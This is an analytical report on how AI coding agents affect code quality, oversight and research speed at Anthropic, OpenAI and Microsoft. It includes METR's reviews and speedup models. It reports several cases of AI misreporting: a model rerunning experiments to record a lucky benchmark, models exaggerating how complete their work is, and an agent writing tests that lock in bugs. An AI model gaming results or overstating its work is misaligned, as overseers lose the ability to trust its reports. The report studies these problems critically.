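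Using AI may erode senior engineers' skills and keep junior engineers from developing them. One senior engineer, having learned to program "the hard way", mostly used AI where they already knew what a good answer would look like. They thought someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving instead of accepting whatever the model wrote. Shen and Tamkin's trial, published the following month, supports this concern, since the people who used AI did especially badly on debugging questions.

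One interviewee cared less about being able to work alone than about being able to use AI safely on important tasks. Some engineers occasionally solved a problem by hand to maintain their skills, even when they knew Claude could do it.

The average number of human messages in a Claude Code session also fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025, while the estimated difficulty of the tasks rose. This may be because Claude needed less correction or because people checked its work less. The study shows that Anthropic's engineers consider the paradox a real risk, but it didn't test their skills, so it doesn't show that their supervision has got worse.

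### Engineers who weren't worried

Some engineers thought the concern about losing skills was misplaced. One said their skills were definitely atrophying but "could come back if they ever needed to". Another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third said AI helped them learn by letting them test more ideas. One rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will return to how it was before good AI tools.

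Others pointed out that programmers have given up low-level work before. They once managed computer memory by hand, and modern programming languages now do most of that work. Few people regret the change, although one engineer noted that most programmers lost their deep understanding of memory because of it.

The comparison is imperfect because Claude can misunderstand a request or invent a function that doesn't exist, so somebody still has to check its code. Programmers can usually trust a programming language without looking at what it does underneath, because it follows fixed rules. The comparison will become more accurate as models become more reliable. Lost skills may also not return when needed, because a reviewer who misses a bug may not realise that their skills have declined.

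### How far to trust the staff study

The answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic asked respondents for their names in the first question, and later for their teams and when they had joined the company. It warns that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits or misremembered how they worked a year earlier.

Anthropic recruited 68 of the 132 survey respondents through posts in internal chat channels. It also contacted 207 people directly, and 64 of them (31%) responded. It then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions, positive or negative, were probably more likely to take part.

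Employees who sign their names have more reason to praise their company's product than to criticise it, so the complaints are more believable than the reported gains. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occurred at Anthropic, but weak evidence of how many people had them.

### Anthropic's verdict on Claude's code

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* is much more positive. Claude was writing most of the company's code by then. The essay calls code good if it works and another engineer can understand and build on it.

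Anthropic reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. It also used a separate Claude model to grade Claude Code sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user asked without needing correction. For the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

A Claude judge may miss the same mistakes as the Claude agent it is judging. The definition of success is a bigger problem. If an agent writes a refund page for an online shop, the engineer accepts it, and the accounts turn out to be wrong a month later, the session would probably still count as a success. An engineer who has stopped reading code closely will also make fewer corrections, which raises the success rate without improving the code. These problems probably can't explain such a large rise,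 but they make 76% a poor estimate of how often the code was correct.

The evidence on maintainability is staff opinion. In an essay, Anthropic reported that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. It said there was no full consensus but didn't say how many people disagreed. A highlighted sentence in the essay leaves out the disagreement and presents the comparison as fact. Anthropic also expected Claude's code to become better than human code within the year.

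Outside evidence fits the first half of this account. The project maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes for METR would have rejected many that passed the tests. The newest model in that study was from late 2025, so the study can't show whether Claude's code had caught up by the middle of 2026.

Code is easier to maintain if someone remembers why it works as it does. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another had written no code for about five months.

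### Automated review at Anthropic

Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. To test this review process, Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and concluded that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents before they reached users.

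If 30 bugs had caused incidents, for example, the reviewer would have caught about ten. That would still be useful, because all 30 had got past the checks in place at the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the reviewer raises false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every change would catch all 30 bugs without helping engineers tell which changes had them. Engineers who see many false alarms also become less likely to believe correct warnings, which help only if they are believed.

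Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching mistakes that some of the world's best engineers had missed. The company doesn't say when the incidents happened or how much of the faulty code AI had written. The result also can't show how well Claude would catch bugs in its own code, since it might overlook the same problems when reviewing the code as when writing it.

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code. The company expects engineers to stop writing code and only review it once AI's code is as good as theirs. That would worsen the paradox of supervision, since new engineers would have to learn to judge code without ever having written much.

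### Mistakes in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a lab's report on a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives three examples of mistakes the company would not expect from its own researchers and engineers.

In one of them, an engineer was simplifying a program that sends messages to Claude. After certain user messages, the program inserted a fake assistant reply, "Acknowledged." The engineer asked whether this was necessary, or whether Anthropic's system would accept two user messages in a row.

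The model answered that it would, and suggested that the fake reply was there to help with caching, which saves work by reusing earlier results. It then reversed its answer and wrote that Anthropic's system rejected consecutive user messages, relying on an outdated passage of documentation recalled from memory. When the engineer asked it to test this, it sent two messages in a row and the system accepted both. The model then wrote that it had been "wrong on all counts", although its first answer had been right.

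The model gave two contradictory answers with equal confidence, so its confidence didn't help in choosing between them. One quick test at the start would have settled the question. An engineer who accepted the second answer would have kept a pointless piece of code, and the next reader would probably have assumed it was there for a reason.

In another example, the user caught four separate errors in a technical tutorial the model wrote, and kept finding errors after twice asking it to check the facts. In the third, after speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one as a new best.

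Anthropic chose these examples from internal reports because they were representative and easy to share, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. It says several full-time staff had been working on these problems for months.

According to the system card, the model also caught even very subtle bugs in code review, and outside testers found that it falsely claimed success much less often than its predecessor. But its own mistakes were sometimes subtler and took longer to find. It might change how existing code behaved in a way that wasn't obvious, and its notes often assumed knowledge the reader lacked. Several engineers said the limit was now their own ability to check its work. Anthropic also said the model couldn't be left alone to fix problems in live systems, partly because it often mistook correlation for causation.

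Some of these problems continued in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model often states guesses as facts, even when they are easy to check. The model also exaggerates how complete its work is, fails to verify important claims and ignores key instructions. Anthropic calls the model's weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models. It reports fewer reckless actions, and says the largest group of related problems involved Claude destroying its own work. Anthropic quotes no examples this time, so readers have less evidence for judging the problems themselves.

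### Cleaning up after Codex at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a more extreme experiment, in which a small team built an internal product using Codex to write all the code. The team started in late August 2025, and five months later the product had about a million lines of code.

Codex tends to copy patterns it finds in the codebase, including bad ones. If an engineer at the online shop had once duplicated the discount calculation, for example, an agent might take that as the normal way to do things and make more copies. OpenAI's team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". As Codex produced more code, they couldn't keep up, so they automated the work:

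1. The engineers wrote down "golden principles" in the codebase. One tells agents to use shared functions instead of writing new ones for the same job. Another tells them to check the form of incoming data instead of guessing it.
2. Codex regularly scans the code for anything that breaks these principles and updates a quality grade for each part of the product.
3. Codex opens small pull requests to fix what it finds. Most take a person less than a minute to review.

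Automatic checks also reject code that breaks the product's planned structure, with error messages that tell the agent how to fix it.

The Friday clean-ups took time, but probably less than the agents saved, since Lopopolo estimates that the project took about a tenth as long as it would have by hand. The remedy is harder to judge because Lopopolo gives no bug counts and doesn't say how much time people now spend on cleaning up. Human review is optional, and agents do almost all the reviewing. That may be an acceptable risk for an internal product with hundreds of users, but less so for a payment system. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't know how well the design of a fully agent-written product will hold up over several years.

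*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, takes a similar view of the method's limits. It argues that rules and checks can capture only some of what experienced developers know, so the aim should be to direct people's attention to where it matters most.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic has also tested how agents manage with little human supervision. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines over two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

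Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automated tests to prevent this, but reports that new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini also tried hard to fix several of the compiler's remaining faults but didn't fully succeed.

The agents also kept reimplementing existing functions, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicates. OpenAI's team needed a rule against the same problem. The repository studies of Cursor and coding agents didn't find a clear rise in duplication, perhaps because people were directing those projects more closely.

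Carlini judges the code's quality to be reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. Anthropic published the source code, so others could check it. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed it and was generally impressed. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products for a living, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

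### Microsoft's public record

The most detailed comparison of code changes by AI and humans comes from Microsoft, which makes GitHub Copilot. In March 2026 it published an account by Stephen Toub, a developer on .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running programs. Over ten months, Copilot's coding agent opened 878 pull requests in the main .NET codebase. Excluding those still open, developers merged 68% of the agent's pull requests, compared with 87% of those from Microsoft staff.

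Developers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of the other 4,251 (0.8%). With only three reverts, the agent's true revert rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%. That range excludes a very high rate but includes one twice that of the other pull requests.

Staff gave the agent simpler, better-defined tasks and kept more of the difficult work, which should have made the agent look better. But some rejected pull requests were still useful. Toub once asked the agent to change how .NET handled certain text patterns, and the tests it had to alter showed that the existing behaviour was deliberate. Toub closed the request, but the attempt had saved several hours of investigation. The "human" pull requests weren't free of AI either, and Toub's impression is that most now involve significant AI help.

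At the start of the experiment, the agent couldn't test its own work because Microsoft hadn't told it how to build .NET and its security settings blocked the downloads it needed. LeadDev describes an early case in which the agent patched a symptom without finding the cause and then wrote tests for the patch. Developers merged 38% of its pull requests before the first fixes to the setup and 69% afterwards. Toub attributes the increase to better preparation, but the agent's models also changed during those ten months, and the 38% comes from only a few early pull requests, so preparation may not explain the whole increase.

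About two-thirds of the lines in the agent's merged pull requests were test code, and some of its tests treated an existing bug as correct behaviour. For example, if an online shop refunds too much, such a test would check that it keeps doing so. The test fails when someone fixes the bug, which makes the fix look like a mistake.

Code review was a problem here too. Toub opened nine pull requests from a phone during a flight, which gave colleagues an estimated five to nine hours of reviewing. Three were still open a week later.

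Google's research is less directly comparable. Its 2024 trial timed its own engineers on a single task, and its DORA surveys cover many organisations. Neither compares the defects in AI-written and human-written code in Google's products.

### Why the labs publish bad news

Companies that sell AI tools seem to have little reason to publicise the tools' faults, which makes these admissions more believable, but some of the admissions are also useful to the companies. Anthropic uses the list of mistakes in the Mythos Preview system card to help argue that the model is safe to use, because it can't yet replace the company's researchers and so stays below a risk threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

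The labs also tend to describe problems that their own products can solve. OpenAI uses Codex to clean up code that Codex wrote, and Anthropic uses Claude to help with the review backlog that Claude created. Saying that AI's code was worse than human code last year, is equal now and will soon be better also helps the labs promote their next models.

Other disclosures are harder to explain as attempts to gain customers. Anthropic, for example, quotes an engineer who feels they are "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information in August 2026 that it didn't have to disclose. That favourable view assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst information.

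Checks by outsiders help with that problem. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended larger surveys with better questions, and more evidence from other sources. Anthropic had given METR access to material that wasn't public, including the survey questions and some results of internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also asked a Claude model to look for omissions in its August report. The model's response began with a statement of its own conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

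### What outsiders can and can't check

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives separate defect rates for AI-written and human-written code in these accounts. Anthropic could probably calculate them. It already estimates which merged lines Claude wrote, although it says this tracking has gaps, and it has identified the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Combining the two would show whether Claude's code causes more or fewer incidents per line than human code. Anthropic could publish the result without revealing any code.

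The accounts also leave out how often the automated reviewer is wrong and what share of changes a person still reads. Anthropic withholds many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its research because it considers them sensitive.

Outsiders can inspect Microsoft's pull requests and the source code of Anthropic's compiler, and anyone with access to Anthropic's models can repeat the test of two messages in a row. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's clean-up system works, repeat Anthropic's review of past incidents, or test whether Claude's code is as good as that of Anthropic's engineers. To compare Claude's code with the engineers', an independent group would need access to a random sample of merged changes and to engineers who could rate them without knowing who wrote each one.

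## How much faster AI labs say they now work

Anthropic has published more than one figure for how much AI speeds up its work. Someone who says "8 times" and someone who says "less than 2 times" can both be quoting the company correctly, because the figures count different things:

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | May 2026 | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
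| 8 times | April to June 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| About 4 times | March 2026 | Research staff's estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI |
| Below 2 times | April 2026 | Anthropic's estimate of AI's effect on the overall pace of progress |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude led |

### The share of code that Claude writes

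In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". News reports mostly repeated the first part.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim. Redwood thought that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Its estimate rested partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders couldn't check it either. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count the many short scripts that researchers run once and throw away. With those included, Redwood thought AI's share was probably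 closer to 90% than to 50%.

Anthropic gave a more precise figure in its June 2026 essay. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The leadership's figure of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include code that ordinary programs generated.

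Even an exact figure for Claude's share of the code wouldn't measure speed. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines a week. If Claude takes over 800 of them, its share is 80% and the team produces as much code as before, perhaps in less time. If people keep writing 1,000 lines and Claude adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but the team merges five times as much code a week.

Redwood guessed that even if the 90% figure were true, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that the quality of merged code would then have to be much lower than before, since engineers at good companies are responsible for what they merge. But well-written code may still not be very useful, for example if it's for a tool that nobody needs.

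### Lines of code per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code, not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The essay that reports these figures opens by giving the baseline as 2021 to 2025 instead of 2024, which isn't equivalent because output was already rising in 2025.

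Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code. But agents sometimes write long solutions anyway, as a few of the AI-assisted programs in Borg and colleagues' experiment suggest.

Combining the first two figures also gives an odd result. If an engineer now merges 8 lines for every line merged in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of them, the 20% not credited to Claude comes to 1.6 lines. That would be more than everything an engineer merged in 2024, even though some staff have nearly stopped writing code by hand. Much of this remainder is probably automatically generated code or unlabelled work by Claude. Either way, some of the eightfold rise may have little to do with how much engineers get done.

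Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would not have had an engineer work on them for that long, so counting them as four years of progress would exaggerate their value.

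METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that each new line is as good and concise as the old ones, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work like the 800 fixes. Because the comparison was with no AI, the figure includes the help that earlier models already gave.

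Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or about possible biases, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate AI's benefit. Anthropic's staff might also have taken "output" to mean either the speed or the value of their work, and technical workers in METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value.

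Staff have given other estimates before and since. A post quoted in *wunan's shortform* puts the median estimate from heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at 2 times and the mean at over 3. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, staff were informally reporting about 12 times with Anthropic's internal models by November 2026. The rise from 2 to 4 to 12 may reflect better models, but the people and the questions also changed, so it isn't a reliable measure of the trend.

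### Why Anthropic put overall progress below a doubling

A lab whose staff produce four times as much does not necessarily make progress four times as fast. Anthropic has to consider the difference because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research. When the Mythos Preview system card was published in April 2026, a model would cross that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling the pace.

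To measure the pace, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score, the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), adapted from an index by the research group Epoch AI. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model on the same scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic then did the following:

1. It plotted the scores of its best models by date.
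2. It chose a date at which to split the timeline, and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after.
3. It divided the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. A result of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast as before.

The result ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the timeline. It was imprecise because few benchmarks were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly and the later lines were based on very few models. But even the lowest estimate was close to a doubling, so the dispute was mainly about the cause.

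Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of AI progress. It said it could trace the gains it had identified to human research, and that the people responsible had confirmed that the AI models of the time gave them no significant help. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive.

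A rise in scores up to Mythos Preview can only reflect help from earlier models, because Mythos Preview didn't exist for most of its own development. The measurement therefore couldn't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors, and the April conclusion was likely to go out of date quickly.

Anthropic argued that the fourfold output its staff estimated doesn't bring fourfold progress, because researchers who produce more ideas still need computing power to test them. From its estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output, it calculated an "overall progress multiplier below 2×", which could mean 1.2 or 1.9. Anthropic thought that doubling progress would require an uplift of roughly 40 times, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about 5 times would be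 enough, if "uplift" means working that much faster. So even if both accept the same survey answer, they disagree about how much researchers' time limits progress.

The card also reports that "early claims of large AI-attributable wins have not held up". In the first weeks of internal use, several people at Anthropic believed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody noticed.

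These checks are more informative than the staff estimates because they were based on what the model had done. Each time, the first impression was too favourable, which is a reason for caution about later claims. But Anthropic doesn't give the number of claims or enough detail for outsiders to judge them, and it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

### METR's criticism of the survey evidence

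Anthropic said that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold mainly because the model did not seem close to being able to replace researchers, especially senior ones. The officer responsible for the safety policy based this judgement on conversations with employees and observation of their work. A survey of 18 people supported this judgement. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

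METR looked closely at this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any field was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion too if it had relied only on the original report.

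It found that the survey in the February report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which was a smaller problem, though one answer can noticeably change the result of a small survey.

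METR's other objection was that AI could become dangerous by greatly speeding up research, even before it could replace researchers. Surveying only whether a model can replace a colleague would miss this. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that came after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

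Some of these criticisms also apply to the April survey. With 18 respondents, one changed answer moves the result by almost 6 percentage points. Anthropic suspected that the optimistic respondents would give less optimistic answers if it discussed their answers with them, as had happened with the previous model. Discussion might clear up misunderstandings, but it might also nudge employees towards the answer their employer expects.

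### The automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how far it has automated its research. The index rates work from level 0 to level 5 by how much of it Claude does without people. Anthropic says that in August, Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). None of the work was fully autonomous.

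The 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic's research goes 26% faster. Suppose a research project would take people 100 hours without AI, and Claude leads the parts that would take 26 of them. There are several possibilities:

- If Claude finishes its parts almost instantly, the project takes 74 hours, and the team can complete about 35% more projects in a year.
- If Claude takes as long as a person would and the rest of the project has to wait for it, the project takes 100 hours, as before.
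- If Claude also halves the time for the parts that people lead, the project takes as little as 37 hours, and the team can complete 2.7 times as many.

The share is 26% in all three cases. It could also rise without saving anyone time, if Claude led extra work that people would not otherwise have started.

Claude made most of the ratings, which is another reason for caution. If it tends to overrate its own role, the share will be too high. The trend would still be informative if that error stayed about the same, but a new version of Claude might rate the same work differently, which could change the share.

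Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and has almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. That seems doubtful, because staff surveyed in April listed week-long ambiguous tasks and research taste among the model's main weaknesses.

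### How close the latest figures are to two

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic continued to put the acceleration below the threshold, describing a considerable speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

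In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, makes similar claims to the August report. Anthropic says the model "remains far from substituting" for its researchers and that its measures show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This wording is compatible with an acceleration that is large but recent, slightly below 2×, or partly due to something other than AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card put the speedup at 1.5× or more.

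The best outside evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took eleven weeks and drew on the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

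METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

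When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

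That 80% may explain how progress could double without AI alone doubling it. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20. If AI accounts for 8 of the extra 10 points, AI alone raised the pace from 10 to 18 points a year, or 1.8 times. The September card and METR's assessment would then be nearly consistent. They also used different evidence, since METR's calculation included unreleased models. Mowshowitz says including those models raised the AECI estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

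Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the policy's wording. Under the version in force since July, as Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

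Outsiders can't check most of the case for a doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. But METR was free to state its main conclusions, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The assessment is therefore much stronger evidence than a staff survey, but it measures progress on tasks with clear answers and may overstate progress on messier work.

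### OpenAI and Google

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that one was a few years off. These predictions don't show how much faster either company works now.

OpenAI and Google have also published figures for particular pieces of software work. Lopopolo's estimate of a tenfold speedup at OpenAI covers a whole new product, while the 16% time saving in Google's 2024 trial comes from a short exercise with much older tools. Neither figure measures how quickly the company's AI models are improving, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up as much as Anthropic.

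## Whether more code means faster AI progress

Extra code speeds up AI progress only if it is useful, lets researchers run more or better experiments, and leads to changes that improve the next model. A lab can lose some of the benefit at each step.

Suppose a researcher thinks a model would improve if its training text contained fewer duplicate pages. An agent writes 2,000 lines of code in an afternoon. About half filter the text and compare the results, and the rest draw charts that nobody needs. To test the idea, the researcher has to train two small models, but the lab's chips are busy until Thursday. When the results come in, the filtered text seems to help. The researcher must then judge whether the gain is real or comes from a bug, and whether it would also appear in a much larger model. The agent may have saved a week of coding, but it didn't shorten the wait for chips or make the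 result easier to interpret.

The last step can fail even when the earlier ones go well. In its June essay, Anthropic describes giving Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

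Time saved can also understate the benefit of AI, because it doesn't count cases where AI makes more valuable work possible (METR, 2026).

### When coding is only part of the job

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much a whole process gains when only one part gets faster. With an extra term for new work such as code review, it is:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s + r)

Here p is the share of the original time that people spent coding, s is how many times faster coding becomes, and r is the extra work, as a share of the original time. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 100 hours, 30 of them spent coding:

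| Change | Hours now | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is 8 times faster | 73.75 | 1.36 times |
| Coding is 8 times faster, but review takes 10 more hours | 83.75 | 1.19 times |
| Coding is instant, with no extra review | 70 | 1.43 times |

Making coding instant instead of 8 times faster would save less than four hours, so better coding agents would hardly help at this point. Avoiding the extra review would save ten hours. The result also depends heavily on p, the share of their time that researchers spend coding. If they had spent half their time coding, making it 8 times faster would make them 1.78 times as fast overall.

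Anthropic applies the same law to its own code review and planning, since staff now have far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In the table's first row, the researcher finishes 1.36 projects in the time that one used to take, and writes 1.36 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code. They must be writing more code for each piece of work or doing different work, so Amdahl's law alone can't convert their eightfold output into a speedup.

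### Computing power as a second input

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, which calculates output from the amounts of each input. One common version, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, allows one input to replace another imperfectly. With equal weights, it is:

progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

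L is researchers' labour, including AI's help, and C is the computing power for experiments. Both are multiples of what the lab would otherwise have had. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. With ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to:

progress = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C)

If AI quadruples researchers' labour and computing power stays fixed, progress is 2 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 1.6 times as fast. Even unlimited labour would only double the pace, because the 0.25 can't fall below zero.

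As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no such ceiling. With equal weights, progress is then the square root of L multiplied by the square root of C. The two versions give similar answers for small gains in labour but very different ones for large gains:

| Labour | Progress with ρ = −1 | Progress with Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
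| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 40 times | 1.95 times | 6.3 times |

This may explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Redwood Research over how much uplift would double progress. Anthropic's figure of roughly 40 times is about what the formula gives with ρ = −1, though the company hasn't published its method and may have used a different formula. Redwood Research thinks Cobb-Douglas is closer to the truth, with exponents of about 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. With those exponents, four times the labour would make research about 2.15 times as productive.

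Redwood also assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take about 5.3 times the labour. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood also considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would make research 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

If unlimited labour can only double research progress, and a third of AI progress comes from training runs, then faster researchers could multiply the overall pace by at most 1.67. METR's central estimate in its November assessment was a factor of 2, mostly due to AI. This is only weak evidence against such a low ceiling, because METR also thought 1.3 was plausible.

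Labs could provide better evidence by comparing teams that have similar staff but different numbers of chips. If the teams with more chips produce many more improvements, computing power is scarce. If they don't, labour probably matters more. The teams would need to be working on similar problems, since labs tend to give extra chips to their most promising projects.

### What eight times as much code implies

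In July 2026, METR published a note in which Kwa tries to infer the gain in researchers' output from Anthropic's code volume. By researcher uplift, Kwa means how many times faster researchers would have to do everything, including thinking and meetings, to get the same benefit without AI. The calculation makes four main assumptions:

- New lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones.
- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer from people Kwa asked.
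- AI doesn't help with anything except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

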